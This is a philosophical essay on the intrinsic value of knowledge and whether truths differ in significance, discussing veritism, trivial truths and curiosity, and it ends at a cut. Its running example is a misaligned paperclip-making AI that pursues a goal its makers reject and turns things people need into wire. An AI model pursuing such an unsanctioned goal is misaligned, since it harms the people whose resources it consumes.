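# How the intrinsic value of knowledge depends on significance and depth

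## What it means for knowledge to be good in itself

Knowledge is useful, and many philosophers hold that it is also good in itself. On their view, it is better for someone to understand how the planets move than for no one to, even if nothing further ever comes of it. Some truths, such as the laws of motion, seem very much worth knowing, while others, such as the distance between two grains of sand, seem hardly worth knowing at all. Defenders of the view disagree about whether deep, general and explanatory truths have more intrinsic value or every piece of knowledge counts equally, and the question is not easy to settle.

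Imagine a powerful AI whose only final goal is to make more paperclips. It is misaligned in the usual sense, because its makers did not intend this goal and would reject it. The AI learns only what serves its goal, and in time it has three kinds of knowledge. The first is a unified physical theory, a short set of laws from which it can work out how matter behaves. The second is engineering derived from that theory, made up of principles about heat, strain and wear, and designs for mines, mills and wire-bending machines. The third is an inventory of the position, temperature and condition of every part it owns. The theory might fill a few pages, while the inventory has trillions of entries, and hardly any entry explains another. Suppose that all of it is true and that the AI has good evidence for all of it. Is any of this knowledge good in itself, and is some of it better than the rest?

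### Value in itself and value as a means

Something has instrumental value when it leads to something else of value, and intrinsic value when it is good in itself, apart from what it leads to. Cash in a mattress, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, is good only for what it can buy, whereas people want health partly for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reaches the same distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need, then why it is good that their needs be met, and so on, until the only answer left is that the thing just is good.

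G. E. Moore, one of the first to examine intrinsic value closely, proposed testing for it by asking whether a thing would still be good if it existed alone. To apply this test to the paperclip maker, we imagine its mind without the mines, the mills or the paperclips, understanding the laws of physics but never using them. If that is better than nothing, the understanding of physics has intrinsic value.

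A belief is true only if the world outside it is as the belief represents it, so knowledge is hard to call intrinsically valuable if, as Moore came to hold, a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic properties. One response is that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to something else. The stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* repeats, is a dress that people prize above an exact replica because Princess Diana owned it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in the first of the 2023 Uehiro Lectures at the University of Oxford, instead counts the belief and the fact together as one whole. On his account, the belief alone has no value, and often the fact has none either, but the match between them does. He borrows from Moore the idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values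 its parts would have alone. For example, two states worth five units each might be worth fifteen when suitably joined. The choice between these two responses makes little difference to how we rank knowledge of physics against knowledge of an inventory.

Whether knowledge has intrinsic value is a separate question from whether the whole situation is good. The paperclip-making machine's knowledge of physics may well have disastrous effects, since it helps the machine turn many things that people need into wire. But most value is what philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts for something but can be outweighed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who goes to hospital with a dislocated shoulder and catches meningitis in the waiting room. The visit was a disaster for him, but the mended shoulder still counts in its favour. Similarly, someone can consistently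 hold that the machine's knowledge of physics is good in itself and that it would be far better if the machine had never existed.

Being good in itself is also different from being good for somebody. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one may doubt that it is good that the villain is healthy. Hurka makes both claims about knowledge, that it makes the knower's life go better and that people have ethical reasons to promote it in themselves and others. The two are fairly easy to separate in the case of the paperclip maker, because one may be unsure whether the machine has a life that can go well or badly and still ask whether it is good that its knowledge exists.

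Epistemic value differs from ethical value. Epistemic value is value from the standpoint of getting things right, so a true belief about the number of screws in a drawer has more of it than a false one. Ethical value gives reasons to want a state of affairs and to bring it about. A burglar's technique can be excellent by the standards of burglary without giving anyone a reason to want more of it. In the same way, a belief can fully succeed by the standards of inquiry and still leave open whether anyone has reason to care about it. Hurka allows that knowledge may have both kinds of value, but his subject is the ethical kind. The question about the paperclip maker's three stores is also about ethical value.

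### True belief, knowledge and understanding

So far "knowledge" has covered several distinct states. Suppose that high water at a certain harbour will come at ten past three this afternoon. One swimmer believes this because that time would suit her, and she happens to be right. She has only a true belief. Another swimmer knows it because he has read the harbour's tide table. The harbour master also knows why it is so. While the Earth turns once, the Moon moves along its orbit, and the harbour needs roughly fifty minutes more to catch up with it. She can therefore tell that tomorrow's high water will come at about four, and the Moon is also part of her explanation of why the tides run highest around new and full moon. She has understanding, which means she grasps how the truths about the matter fit together, and especially how some of them explain others.

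Knowledge is more than true belief backed by good evidence. If the second swimmer reads a tide table left up from last year, and its figure for this date happens to match this year's, his belief is true and he has a respectable reason for it, but he does not know when high water is. Philosophers call such cases Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, and most of them conclude that knowledge also requires a non-accidental link between belief and fact, though they disagree about what the link is. On Hurka's account, the facts that make the belief true must help to explain why the believer has the evidence. When someone sees a sheep in a field, the sheep causes the experience that justifies the belief. Knowledge of the future needs a common cause. Someone who sees a farmer leading a sheep towards the field can know that it will be there later, because the farmer's walk explains both what the observer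 sees and where the sheep ends up. An up-to-date tide table fits the same pattern, because the Moon's motion explains both the time of high water and, through the observations the forecasters relied on, the printed figure.

Hurka also insists that justification requires responding to evidence, not just having a reliable process. An accurate thermometer is reliable, but he does not think accurate thermometers make the world much better. Much of the paperclip maker's inventory must consist of sensor readings. On this view, a reading becomes a candidate for intrinsic value only when the machine takes it as evidence and believes something because of it.

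In the *Meno*, Plato raises the question of why it matters whether one knows or merely believes truly. Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets the traveller there as surely as knowledge does. Plato's answer is that knowledge is tied down, so a traveller who knows the way will not lose heart when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this practical advantage is not dependable, because people cling to baseless beliefs at least as firmly as to well-founded ones. Hurka answers that knowledge is intrinsically better because it contains both the exercise of reason and a match with the world, and joins the two. He leaves open whether the joining adds a lot of value or only a little, and some philosophers deny that it adds any. Veritists hold that true belief is the only basic good in this area, while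 others give first place to understanding.

### The case for intrinsic value

The best-known argument that more than feeling matters comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. Someone floating in its tank would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and would neither remember choosing the tank nor suspect being in it. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and he concluded that they want to be in contact with reality and not just to feel as if they were. He later added that people desire this contact because it is valuable, and that their desire is not what makes it valuable. Knowledge is part of what a person loses in the tank, since they are wrong about nearly everything that seems to be going on. The argument is best read as an inference to the best explanation.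 People care about reality for its own sake, and the simplest explanation is that it is worth caring about.

Experiments have cast some doubt on that inference. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports Dan Weijers's finding that only 16 percent of 79 subjects would plug into Nozick's machine. But Felipe De Brigard told subjects that they were already in the machine. Of those who would wake up in a maximum security prison, 87 percent preferred to stay, as did half of those who would wake up as a millionaire in Monaco. So people may just dislike leaving the life they have. Rowland responded with a version in which a stranger has spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and will be equally happy whichever he chooses. Seventy-three of 81 subjects said that he should choose the real life.

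The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticizes Rowland for giving subjects no way to answer that the two lives are equally good. The omission is real, but it probably did not matter much, because Rowland asked for explanations and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious worry is that choosing the real life in this version means giving up no pleasure. Someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure counts should still choose it, in case they are wrong. So the result is decent evidence that contact with reality counts for something with most people, but almost no evidence of how much. De Brigard's results suggest that a miserable enough reality outweighs it.

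The argument has another limit, which matters more for the paperclip maker. A person in the tank can still do arithmetic, and if the programmers copied a real physics textbook into her simulated library, she can presumably learn real physics from it. She has lost knowledge of her own situation, including where she is, whether anyone loves her, and whether the novel exists. Hurka says the missing knowledge is especially knowledge of one's place in the world. These are particular facts about a single life and lack the generality of a physical law. The experience machine therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that some knowledge is good in itself than to the claim that knowledge of physics is.

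Support for the value of physics has to come from more direct judgements, which philosophers have long made. Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza and Hegel all held that knowledge is good in itself. In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross named four intrinsic goods: virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he ranked knowledge above correct opinion, and knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts. Philosophers who now draw up "objective lists" of things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them commonly include knowledge. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the longest, includes truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, alongside goods such as friendship, beauty and adventure. This agreement gives some support to the view that knowledge is good in itself,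 but each list is based on what its maker finds good on reflection, so it won't persuade a reader who judges differently.

### The sceptic's reply

Hedonists, including Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, so they deny that knowledge is good in itself. They can still accept that knowledge is precious. Knowledge of mechanics lets people build vehicles, knowledge of the seasons tells them when to plant, and finding things out is often a delight. Since knowledge is so often useful or enjoyable, a hedonist can add, it would be surprising if people had not come to prize it even when it is neither. Matthew Silverstein makes a similar argument about the experience machine, that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine.

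Silverstein's reply is doubtful because people who refuse the machine knowingly choose less pleasure, so he has to suppose that they have a hidden wish for pleasure despite openly preferring something else. The milder suggestion, that people have come to value knowledge for itself because it has long been useful, is harder to dismiss, but it explains where the attitude comes from without showing that it is mistaken. (People may have become attached to their friends in a similar way.) Against hedonism, Moore compared a world that contained only pleasure with one that had slightly less pleasure but also had knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. He thought it absurd to prefer the first, though a determined hedonist will still prefer it. Hurka acknowledges that he has offered nothing to convince anyone who denies that knowledge is intrinsically good. He says he aims to show how, if knowledge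 is good, its value could rest on its nature.

The question about the three stores depends on that same condition. If the hedonists are right, the value of the paperclip maker's physics, engineering and inventory is just the pleasure they cause minus the pain, and they have no other value to rank.

Trivial truths are some of the best examples for sceptics who doubt that knowledge is good in itself. If nobody could use or enjoy knowing the exact number of blades of grass in a lawn a hundred years ago, it is hard to feel that the loss of that truth matters at all. The hedonist concludes that knowledge is valuable only for its use and the enjoyment it brings. A defender of knowledge can answer in one of two ways. The first is to hold that all knowledge is equally good in itself, and that knowing about the grass seems worthless only because we have other things to do. The second is to hold that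 the value of a truth depends on its significance, meaning whatever makes one item of knowledge more worth having for itself than another. On this view, a count of grass has little or no significance, while a fundamental law has a great deal.

The two answers rank the paperclip maker's knowledge differently. If every truth has equal value and we count the entries, the inventory is by far the best thing it knows. If a truth's value depends on its significance, a page of the physics could be worth more than the whole inventory, provided someone can say what significance is.

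## The view that all true beliefs are equally good, and the problem of trivial truths

Anyone who holds that all knowledge is equally good in itself has to explain why knowing the number of blades of grass on a lawn seems so much less worthwhile than knowing a law of motion. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in debates about veritism, the view that true belief is the only basic epistemic good. Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, counts something as a basic good if it is valuable as an end and its value does not come merely from the value of its parts. A veritist can then say that following the evidence is good because it tends to lead to true beliefs, and that knowledge is good because it contains one, but does not explain the value of true belief by any further epistemic good.

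Veritism is attractive because it is economical. We want a jury to weigh the testimony carefully, and the obvious reason is that we want the verdict to be true. If wanting truth also explains why we value evidence, justification and intellectual honesty, a theory of epistemic value has to leave only the value of truth unexplained. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, recalls that not long ago this view was so common among epistemologists that it was hardly worth stating.

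Veritism says that true belief has basic value, but not that every true belief has the same amount of it. The two claims go together naturally if we think of inquiry as earning one point for each truth. *In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard 2021) attributes this picture to Alvin Goldman, the philosopher most closely associated with veritism, and reads him as asking for as many true beliefs as possible. But *Getting it Right* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm 2012) reads Goldman's 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World* as saying that a true belief has value only if it answers a question that the inquirer or her community wants answered. So it is not clear that even Goldman thought all true beliefs were equally valuable.

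### DePaul's two sets of beliefs

Michael DePaul argued in 2001 that veritists are committed to the equality of truths whether they like it or not, and that truths are not equal. Hu sets the argument out roughly as follows:

1. If veritism is true, two sets of beliefs with the same number of truths in them must have the same epistemic value.
2. Some sets with the same number of truths in them differ in epistemic value.
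3. So veritism is false.

DePaul takes the first premise for granted. It seems to rest on the idea that true beliefs are all equally true, so if truth is the only source of value, only the number of true beliefs can make a difference.

For the second premise, DePaul asks us to pick a well-established scientific theory and add all the evidence on which we accept it. If we pick continental drift, the theory and its evidence (such as the fit of the coastlines and the matching fossils on either side of an ocean) might come to five hundred beliefs. We then compare these with five hundred justified true beliefs of another sort. Some are simple sums, such as that 212 and 9 make 221, and others are about passing sensations, such as that one's left knee has just started to itch. DePaul suspects that most of us will judge the first set epistemically better, not just more useful. If we do, epistemic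 value depends on something besides the number of truths.

Other philosophers have made the point with simpler examples. William Alston remarked that if piling up truths were our only aim in thinking, we could hardly do better than memorize telephone directories. Ernest Sosa used the example of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Pritchard adds that the problem arises for whole inquiries as well as for single truths. Serious research may fail, while an effort to collect trivial truths is sure to succeed, so someone who wanted only to have as many true beliefs as possible would give up the research.

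We probably judge the theory of continental drift to be better partly because it leads to other truths, but that does not seem to be the whole reason. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm compare the belief that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate with the belief, which they suppose true, that an even number of people have visited the David Hume memorial. They accept that the first may produce more true beliefs, but think it is also better in its own right. Pritchard points out that a weighty truth is not guaranteed to generate more truths than a trivial one, and that we would prefer the weighty truth even if it did not.

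Much of the evidence in DePaul's better set is trivial taken piece by piece. That a certain fossil lay four metres up a certain cliff is no more interesting, by itself, than the distance between two grains of sand. It belongs in the better set because it supports something further, which the facts about the sand and the telephone directory do not. So the set may be better largely because of how its members are connected, and not because each of them is better than a belief about a sum or an itch. A furnace reading that helped the paperclip maker confirm its theory of heat would belong to a set like DePaul's better one, but a reading of the same kind taken only to keep the furnace running would not.

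### Less value, or none?

DePaul needs only the claim that trivial truths are worth less than weighty ones, not the stronger claim that they are worth nothing. The two claims are easy to confuse because the same examples serve for both.

The case that trivial truths are worth less than significant ones is clearest when neither takes any effort to learn. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) describes a choice between two doors. Behind one is the distance in millimetres between two particular grains of sand. Behind the other is the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer who may open only one door will choose the stars. A defender of equality can attribute this choice to usefulness. To remove most of that usefulness, suppose she is alone and will die within the hour. She then has no use for either truth, but presumably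 most people in her place would still choose the stars. She might enjoy learning about the stars more, however, and a hedonist will say that this is the whole difference.

One argument that trivial truths have no value sets aside the effort of learning them. Pritchard thinks that no sensible person would want to know the number of grains of sand on a beach, even if they could learn it without effort. If the truth had any value, he suggests, we should want it at least a little in that case. Sass, in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, mentions another reason. If trivial truths have even a tiny value, and values simply add up, then enough of them will be worth more than a far more interesting truth, which may seem implausible.

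Against this, a very small value would look much like no value at all, and even a number "handed to them on a plate" takes people some attention to read. If we had to believe either the truth about the sand or something false, nearly all of us would take the truth. That is only weak evidence that truth counts even here, because it may show only that error is bad. When the alternative is to have no opinion about the sand, the preference more or less disappears. Treanor remarks that the claim that some truths are not worth knowing at all is much less persuasive if we mean value that is purely epistemic and that other things can outweigh. That seems right. There is good evidence that trivial truths have less value than others, but the evidence that they have none does not distinguish zero from something close to it. The difference hardly matters for a single grain of sand, but it may matter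 a great deal for an inventory with trillions of entries.

A defender of equality can still make a narrower claim. A belief is either true or false, and by that standard the belief about the sand does as well as the belief about the stars. Hu reads Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch as holding something like this. He takes them to think that, from a purely epistemic point of view, it is worth believing a truth such as that the number of grains on a beach is even, and apparently that all true beliefs are equal from that point of view.

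The trouble with this retreat is that epistemic value need not give anyone a reason to want more of it, just as the excellence of a burglar's technique need not. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, makes this point with an imaginary Guild of Right Angle Appreciators, from whose standpoint it is good that two pens on a desk lie at right angles. So even if every entry in the paperclip maker's inventory were epistemically as good as a law of physics, it would not follow that anyone had as much reason to want it to exist.

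### How much truth is there in a sentence?

Treanor thinks the argument from trivial truths fails, and his reply is one of the most influential defences of veritism. He grants that the inquirer should choose the stars, but denies that her choice shows she wants anything besides truth.

He begins with another pair of doors. Behind the first is the truth that a man called Affan has a daughter, and behind the second is the truth that Affan has a daughter and a son. The inquirer should prefer the second door because there is more truth behind it, and nobody would conclude from this that she cares about something other than truth. The two sentences are equally true, but someone who knows the second knows more.

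One might object that this example is a trick, since "Affan has a daughter and a son" joins two truths with "and", whereas the sentences about the sand and the stars each state one. Treanor replies that the trick was in the original example. "Grain x is so many millimetres from grain y" contains no "and", but we could split it into three truths: x is a grain of sand, y is a grain of sand, and x is so many millimetres from y. Adding that x exists and that y exists makes five. We could likewise split the sentence about the stars into the truths that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds are of molecular hydrogen, that the clouds have collapsed, and so on.

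Careful attention to grammar will not solve the problem, because single words can also express a great deal. Bertrand Russell, asked whether "Socrates is dead" states a negative fact, answered that it combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Even "Affan has a daughter" can be spelled out as "Affan has a child, and the child is female". German football reporters use a single word, *Anschlusstreffer*, for a goal that brings a team within one of its opponents, and it would be odd if a German who used it knew only half as much as an English speaker who needed two clauses. Treanor compares sentences to mouthfuls. Counting the swigs it took to empty a bottle of whisky does not tell us how much was in it, and swigs are at least roughly similar in size, whereas sentences can differ in content almost without limit.

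DePaul needs an example of two truths that contain the same amount of truth, one of which is epistemically better to know. Treanor objects that nobody has produced such a pair. People have assumed that each sentence counts as one unit of truth, but this no longer looks plausible once it is stated explicitly.

Treanor's reply to the argument establishes less than it may seem to. He shows that we had no right to assume that the sentence about the stars and the sentence about the sand contain the same amount of truth. To explain the inquirer's choice, a veritist needs the stronger claim that the sentence about the stars contains more, which Treanor does not show. He also acknowledges that truth may not be the only thing of epistemic value.

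### Commas and combustion

Hu first objects that Treanor counts the truths that follow from a sentence, whereas veritists value true beliefs. How many truths a person believes is a question of psychology, and someone who believes the sentence about the sand need not believe everything that follows from it. He might believe only the five truths that Treanor lists, so we can easily imagine two people with equal numbers of true beliefs and make DePaul's comparison.

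This seems too quick. We can stipulate that two people have equally many true beliefs, but it is unclear what this means. Does someone who believes that x is a grain of sand also believe that x is solid, that it is smaller than a house, and that it is not alive? Pritchard notes that it is notoriously hard to say where one belief ends and another begins. Counting beliefs therefore raises the same difficulty that Treanor finds in sentences.

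Hu's second objection avoids the need to count truths exactly by making the numbers very unequal. In his example, one set of beliefs gives the number of commas on every page of every book published since 1990. Hu puts the number of books at more than 2.2 million, so at 250 pages each there would be over half a billion beliefs. The other set contains only the belief that oxygen is necessary for combustion. Hu judges the single belief to be better, and he thinks it absurd to suppose that it contains as many truths as the larger set. So if veritism implies that the larger set is at least as good, veritism is false.

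This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that having more truth means having a greater number of truths. Treanor rejects that view in a later paper, *Truth and Epistemic Value*, where he compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland. If both are wholly accurate, the encyclopedia obviously contains more truth. The number of sentences cannot explain the difference, since a publisher could print the whole encyclopedia as one sentence.

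Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped for a perfect language with exactly one simple sentence for each simple fact, which might let us count truths by counting sentences. Treanor sees no reason to think that ordinary sentences break down into such simple ones. Readers of the pamphlet learn that the castle is made of sandstone, for instance, but they do not learn, even implicitly, everything that sandstone is.

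He also argues that counting would give the wrong answer even if there were simple truths to count. The pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopedia does. Yet each leaves out infinitely many truths, and presumably the same number, just as equally many whole numbers remain whether we remove the first ten or the first thousand. Since the amounts differ but the numbers are the same, an amount of truth cannot in general be a number of truths.

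If this is right, half a billion beliefs about commas may contain very little truth, and Hu's example does not refute Treanor. But Hu also asks what it means for one truth to "contain" others, and this question is harder for the veritist. If it means entailing them, every truth contains infinitely many others, because "grass is green" entails "grass is green or pigs can fly" and any other disjunction of that kind. If it means something we cannot measure, the veritist is not entitled to say that the stars contain more truth than the sand. If it means something we can measure, someone needs to explain how. Treanor expressly declines to say what an amount of truth is and argues only about what it is not.

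One obvious way to measure a truth is by the possibilities it rules out. This works well for Affan, since "a daughter and a son" rules out everything that "a daughter" rules out and more. It works much less well for the cases that started the argument. Neither the truth about the sand nor the truth about the stars entails the other, so we cannot simply see that one rules out more. It is also unclear whether this measure favours the weighty truths. An entry in a telephone directory picks out one ten-digit number from ten billion, and a whole directory rules out far more possibilities, so Alston's memorizer may score rather well.

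### Sass's picture of the whole world

Sass goes further than Treanor by offering a model of what having more truth might be. He calls it a toy model. Usually we say that a proposition is true if it matches some state of affairs, such as the cup's being on the table, and it either matches or fails to match. Sass adds a second kind of match, which comes in degrees, between a whole picture of the world and the world. The picture, R, is a long conjunction of propositions. Its "global correspondence score", which we can write as C(R), lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the picture represents every state of affairs in the world. The significance of a proposition p depends on how much it raises the score:

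significance of p = C(R with p added) − C(R)

Suppose someone's picture scores 0.40. If one truth would raise the score to 0.50 and another would raise it to 0.41, the first has a significance of 0.1 and the second 0.01. Sass chose these increments arbitrarily. To illustrate a large difference in significance, he compares the truth that hydrogen has atomic number 1 with the truth that his office chair is made of mesh.

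The model gives a clear sense to the idea that one truth can be more truth than another. It also lets Sass deny that significance is a second basic value. He holds that truth is valuable because it makes our representations correspond to the world, and that a belief's significance is the degree to which it increases that correspondence. He compares what makes a truth significant to what makes someone happy. A certain brain state may make a person happy, but her happiness has the basic value, and we need not count the brain state as another basic value.

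Sass holds that some states of affairs make more difference than others to representing the world correctly and completely, so the score is not simply the proportion of states of affairs that a picture represents. The reasons hydrogen makes more difference than a chair, he suggests, may include how physically large and how fundamental a truth's subject is, and how general and informative the truth itself is. Later he adds that it may matter whether the properties that a belief mentions really exist, and perhaps whether the belief supports lawlike generalizations. He does not claim that the list is complete, and he gives no formula for weighing its items. He also allows that significance may be primitive, meaning that we cannot analyse it into anything simpler.

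Some items on the list look doubtful. Sass finds it more significant that New York is 306 kilometres from Boston than that two oxygen atoms are a hundredth of a metre apart, and size might explain this. But the distance between two boulders 306 kilometres apart on a lifeless planet seems no more worth knowing than the distance between the atoms. Perhaps New York and Boston matter because people live there, in which case size doesn't explain the judgement.

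The model also makes a truth's significance depend on what else is in the picture. This is often what we want, since a fact that transforms a beginner's picture may add nothing to an expert's. But it makes laws hard to score. If a picture already recorded every particular event, adding a law that covers those events would raise the score if the law is a state of affairs beyond the events, but might not if the law only summarizes them. Philosophers disagree about which it is, and the model has no rule for either case.

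### Curiosity and intellectual virtue

Other veritists have tried to explain significance without measuring amounts of truth. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm reject DePaul's first premise. Veritists claim that only true beliefs have basic epistemic value, which does not imply that all of them do or that all have the same amount. Hu compares this to the claim that only human beings can philosophize, which does not imply that all of them can or that those who can are equally good at it. On Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm's account, a truth is significant if it answers a question that we want answered, either for a practical purpose or out of curiosity. Whether the number of visitors to the Hume memorial is odd or even would become significant to someone who had bet a large sum on it. Otherwise hardly anyone is curious about it, whereas many people are curious about the expansion of the universe. In their view,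 significance determines how much value a true belief has and is not a second value alongside truth.

Hu agrees with them about the first premise but thinks that their explanation is inconsistent. The beliefs about the universe and the memorial are both true, so if one is better, its truth cannot explain all of its value. He proposes treating a significant true belief as an organic whole that is valuable in itself, although neither its truth nor its significance is valuable separately. This preserves veritism, because true beliefs are still the only things with basic value.

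We can write a belief's value under this proposal as t × s, where t is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, and s is its significance. A belief then has no value if it is false or has no significance. Nothing in the formula makes truth the source of the value and significance only a measure of its amount. Significance could equally be the source, with truth as the condition under which it counts. Hu's version has the merit of treating the two alike, but it saves veritism mostly by definition, since significance alone now ranks true beliefs, and Hu leaves open what significance is.

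Pritchard finds it strange to use the two doors against veritism, since someone who cares about the truth would choose the deep truth over, say, the twelfth item on a café menu. He thinks the mistake is to treat the single proposition as the unit of value and then ask why some propositions are better than others. He thinks we should start instead with the intellectually virtuous inquirer, who has traits such as being observant, which she acquired by imitating good examples and exercises out of a love of truth. To love the truth is to want what Pritchard calls "a substantive cognitive contact with reality", and nobody achieves that by collecting as many true propositions as possible. On this view, deep truths are better because the virtuous inquirer's love of truth would lead her to pursue them.

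Levin (2021), in *Intellectually Virtuous Inquirer and the Practical Value of Truth*, objects that Pritchard's account is circular. Weighty truths are better because the virtuous inquirer prefers them, but she is virtuous partly because she prefers them. Pritchard might say that the preference follows from her other virtues. Levin answers that we can conceive of an inquirer who has nearly all of the other virtues and still seeks as many truths as possible. She could be careful, honest and open-minded, and spend her life counting leaves. Pritchard could insist that she does not really love the truth, since she does not want substantive contact with reality. But then his notion of loving the truth already includes the preference for weighty truths.

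Levin seems to be right that the account does not explain why some truths are more significant than others. It may still help us recognize the significant ones, if we can identify good inquirers by example and look at what they pursue. But we would also need to know why they pursue it. Charles Darwin, for example, spent eight years studying barnacles, and many of the truths he learned in that time seem trivial on their own.

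Levin suggests that weighty truths are better because they tend to be more useful. A sailor who knows that magic does not exist, for example, will not buy a charm against the tides. This explanation avoids the circularity, but it accounts only for the instrumental value of weighty truths, not for the intrinsic value that the example of the two doors seemed to show.

A second criticism is that Pritchard's view may no longer be veritism. He says that a gambler whose groundless belief about the roulette wheel turns out to be true has made no contact with reality, so her belief lacks final value. McCraw (2022), in *Duncan Pritchard on the Epistemic Value of Truth*, replies that on the orthodox view a lucky true belief has final value like any other. Either veritists always meant well-grounded true belief and expressed themselves loosely, or Pritchard has replaced the value of truth with the value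 of believing virtuously. McCraw interprets Pritchard's "substantial" truth as truth that isn't due to luck. If that were all it meant, the problem of trivial truths would return, because someone with good callipers can have a well-grounded belief about the distance between two grains of sand.

### Does "more truth" explain significance?

When one truth entails another and adds something to it, as with Affan's children, "more truth" has a plain meaning and explains why the fuller truth is better to know. Sass gives a similar case. It is better to know that an emerald is green than to know only that it is green or a cow, because the first truth contains more information about the emerald. We do not need a second value to explain these cases.

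The comparison between the sand and the stars is not like this, and neither are most comparisons people care about. We first judge that the stars are more worth knowing about, and if we are veritists, we then infer that they must contain more truth. Used this way, "more truth" is another name for significance. Sass's model makes this more precise by treating significance as a contribution to a score, but he fixes the contributions by appeal to a list that includes generality and fundamentality. Any explanation has to come from the items on that list. Because the list is open and has no weights, the model can fit almost any ranking we start with.

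Treanor has still shown that the preference for deep truths is compatible with veritism, so DePaul's argument does not refute veritism. But a veritist who accepts that some truths are better than others needs an account of significance as much as her opponents do, and calling significance an amount of truth does not provide one.

We can see this by trying to score the paperclip maker's knowledge. If each state of affairs has the same weight and a proposition covers only what it explicitly mentions, the inventory scores far higher than the physics, because it mentions trillions of things and the physics mentions only a few. If a law also covers every case to which it applies, the physics probably scores higher, because it applies to every atom, including those the machine doesn't possess. If larger things have extra weight, a mine may count for more than a wire-bending machine. If more fundamental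 things have extra weight, an electron may count for more than either. Each rule gives a definite answer, but the idea of having more truth doesn't determine which rule to use.

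## Whether a truth's significance depends on anyone's interests

A law of physics may seem more worth knowing than the distance between two grains of sand simply because people want to know about physics and not about the sand. On the interest-based view, a truth is significant because someone is curious about it or has a use for it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm relied on this idea when they tied significance to the questions we want answered. The opposing view is that some truths are more significant than others because of how the world is, whatever anyone wants to know, and that curiosity at best helps us find the significant ones.

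William Alston, who used the example of the telephone directories, took the basic goal of cognition to be true belief about matters of interest or importance to us. This excludes the directories, but "interest or importance" covers several different things. I may be curious about a matter, need to know about it for some other purpose, or be indifferent to it although it affects me badly. Only curiosity looks like a source of intrinsic value. A passenger wants to know when her flight leaves in order to catch it, so the truth has instrumental value for her and perhaps no other kind.

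### Curiosity as the source of significance

Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, examines whether we can infer value from curiosity. Quenching a thirst seems good in itself, apart from what the water does for the body, and satisfying curiosity may be good in the same way. Jonathan Kvanvig goes further and holds that we have a general interest in truth, which extends to every particular truth unless something overrides it.

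Grimm doubts that we have any interest in truth in general. Suppose someone in a library turns over a sheet of paper lying face down on the desk. If truth in general attracted her, she could just as well count the 53 motes of dust beside it, or join beliefs she already has with "and" to form new ones. Kvanvig could say that she would eventually count the dust if she had enough time. Grimm replies that an immortal life in which counting dust became worthwhile would be dreary. He takes a truth's complete lack of appeal, even to someone who has put practical matters aside, as the best evidence we have that it is not worth knowing for its own sake.

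Grimm compares wanting the truth with wanting to read *Don Quixote*. A reader may want to read the novel for its own sake because it is funny and poignant, without thinking that reading just anything is worthwhile. She has no wish to read the fine print of a shop catalogue. Similarly, we want the truth for its own sake about some topics and not others. He identifies two kinds of question that people ask without prompting. One is why things are this way rather than that, for example why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. The other is what somebody is doing, as when a stranger in a café takes out a book.

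Grimm thinks that curiosity about other people comes mostly from practical concerns. Many academics eagerly follow reports of which professors are moving to which universities. He suspects they would lose interest in similar reports from a planet of Alpha Centauri once the novelty wore off, because those moves could not affect them. Curiosity about the tides comes instead from puzzlement, the sense that things might have been otherwise and that something must explain why they are as they are. Tides on the distant planet would presumably puzzle us as much as our own do. So the curiosity that Grimm regards as properly epistemic also depends least on the inquirer's own situation. This gives some support to the view that curiosity responds to significance rather than creating it.

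Grimm's appeal to puzzlement does not exclude trivial truths as neatly as he hopes. He cites Alston's point that we can ask for an explanation of anything. We can ask, for example, why one grain of sand is three millimetres from another rather than four. This question has exactly the form that Grimm favours, but its answer, some history of wind and waves, seems hardly worth having. Grimm could reply that nobody is puzzled by the grains, but then the form of the question does not separate the tides from the sand, and we still need to know why only the tides puzzle us.

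Curiosity and significance also diverge in other ways. Helms, in *On What We Should Believe*, imagines a woman called Marie who has the dull job of researching the history of potato prices. She finds out that a potato could cost its own weight in gold in Alaska during the gold rush. She was not curious beforehand, yet she has learned something interesting. An interest theorist can explain this case by counting a truth as significant if it would interest her once she came across it. Cases of misplaced curiosity, which Helms takes from the philosopher Michael Brady, are harder for the theorist to explain. Someone fooled by a charlatan may be intensely curious about what the experts on crystal healing believe. Someone else may wonder about the ratio of blue to red books in a library while thinking the answer worthless. Both can satisfy their curiosity with a truth, but it is doubtful that either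 gains much by it.

### Kitcher on significance in science

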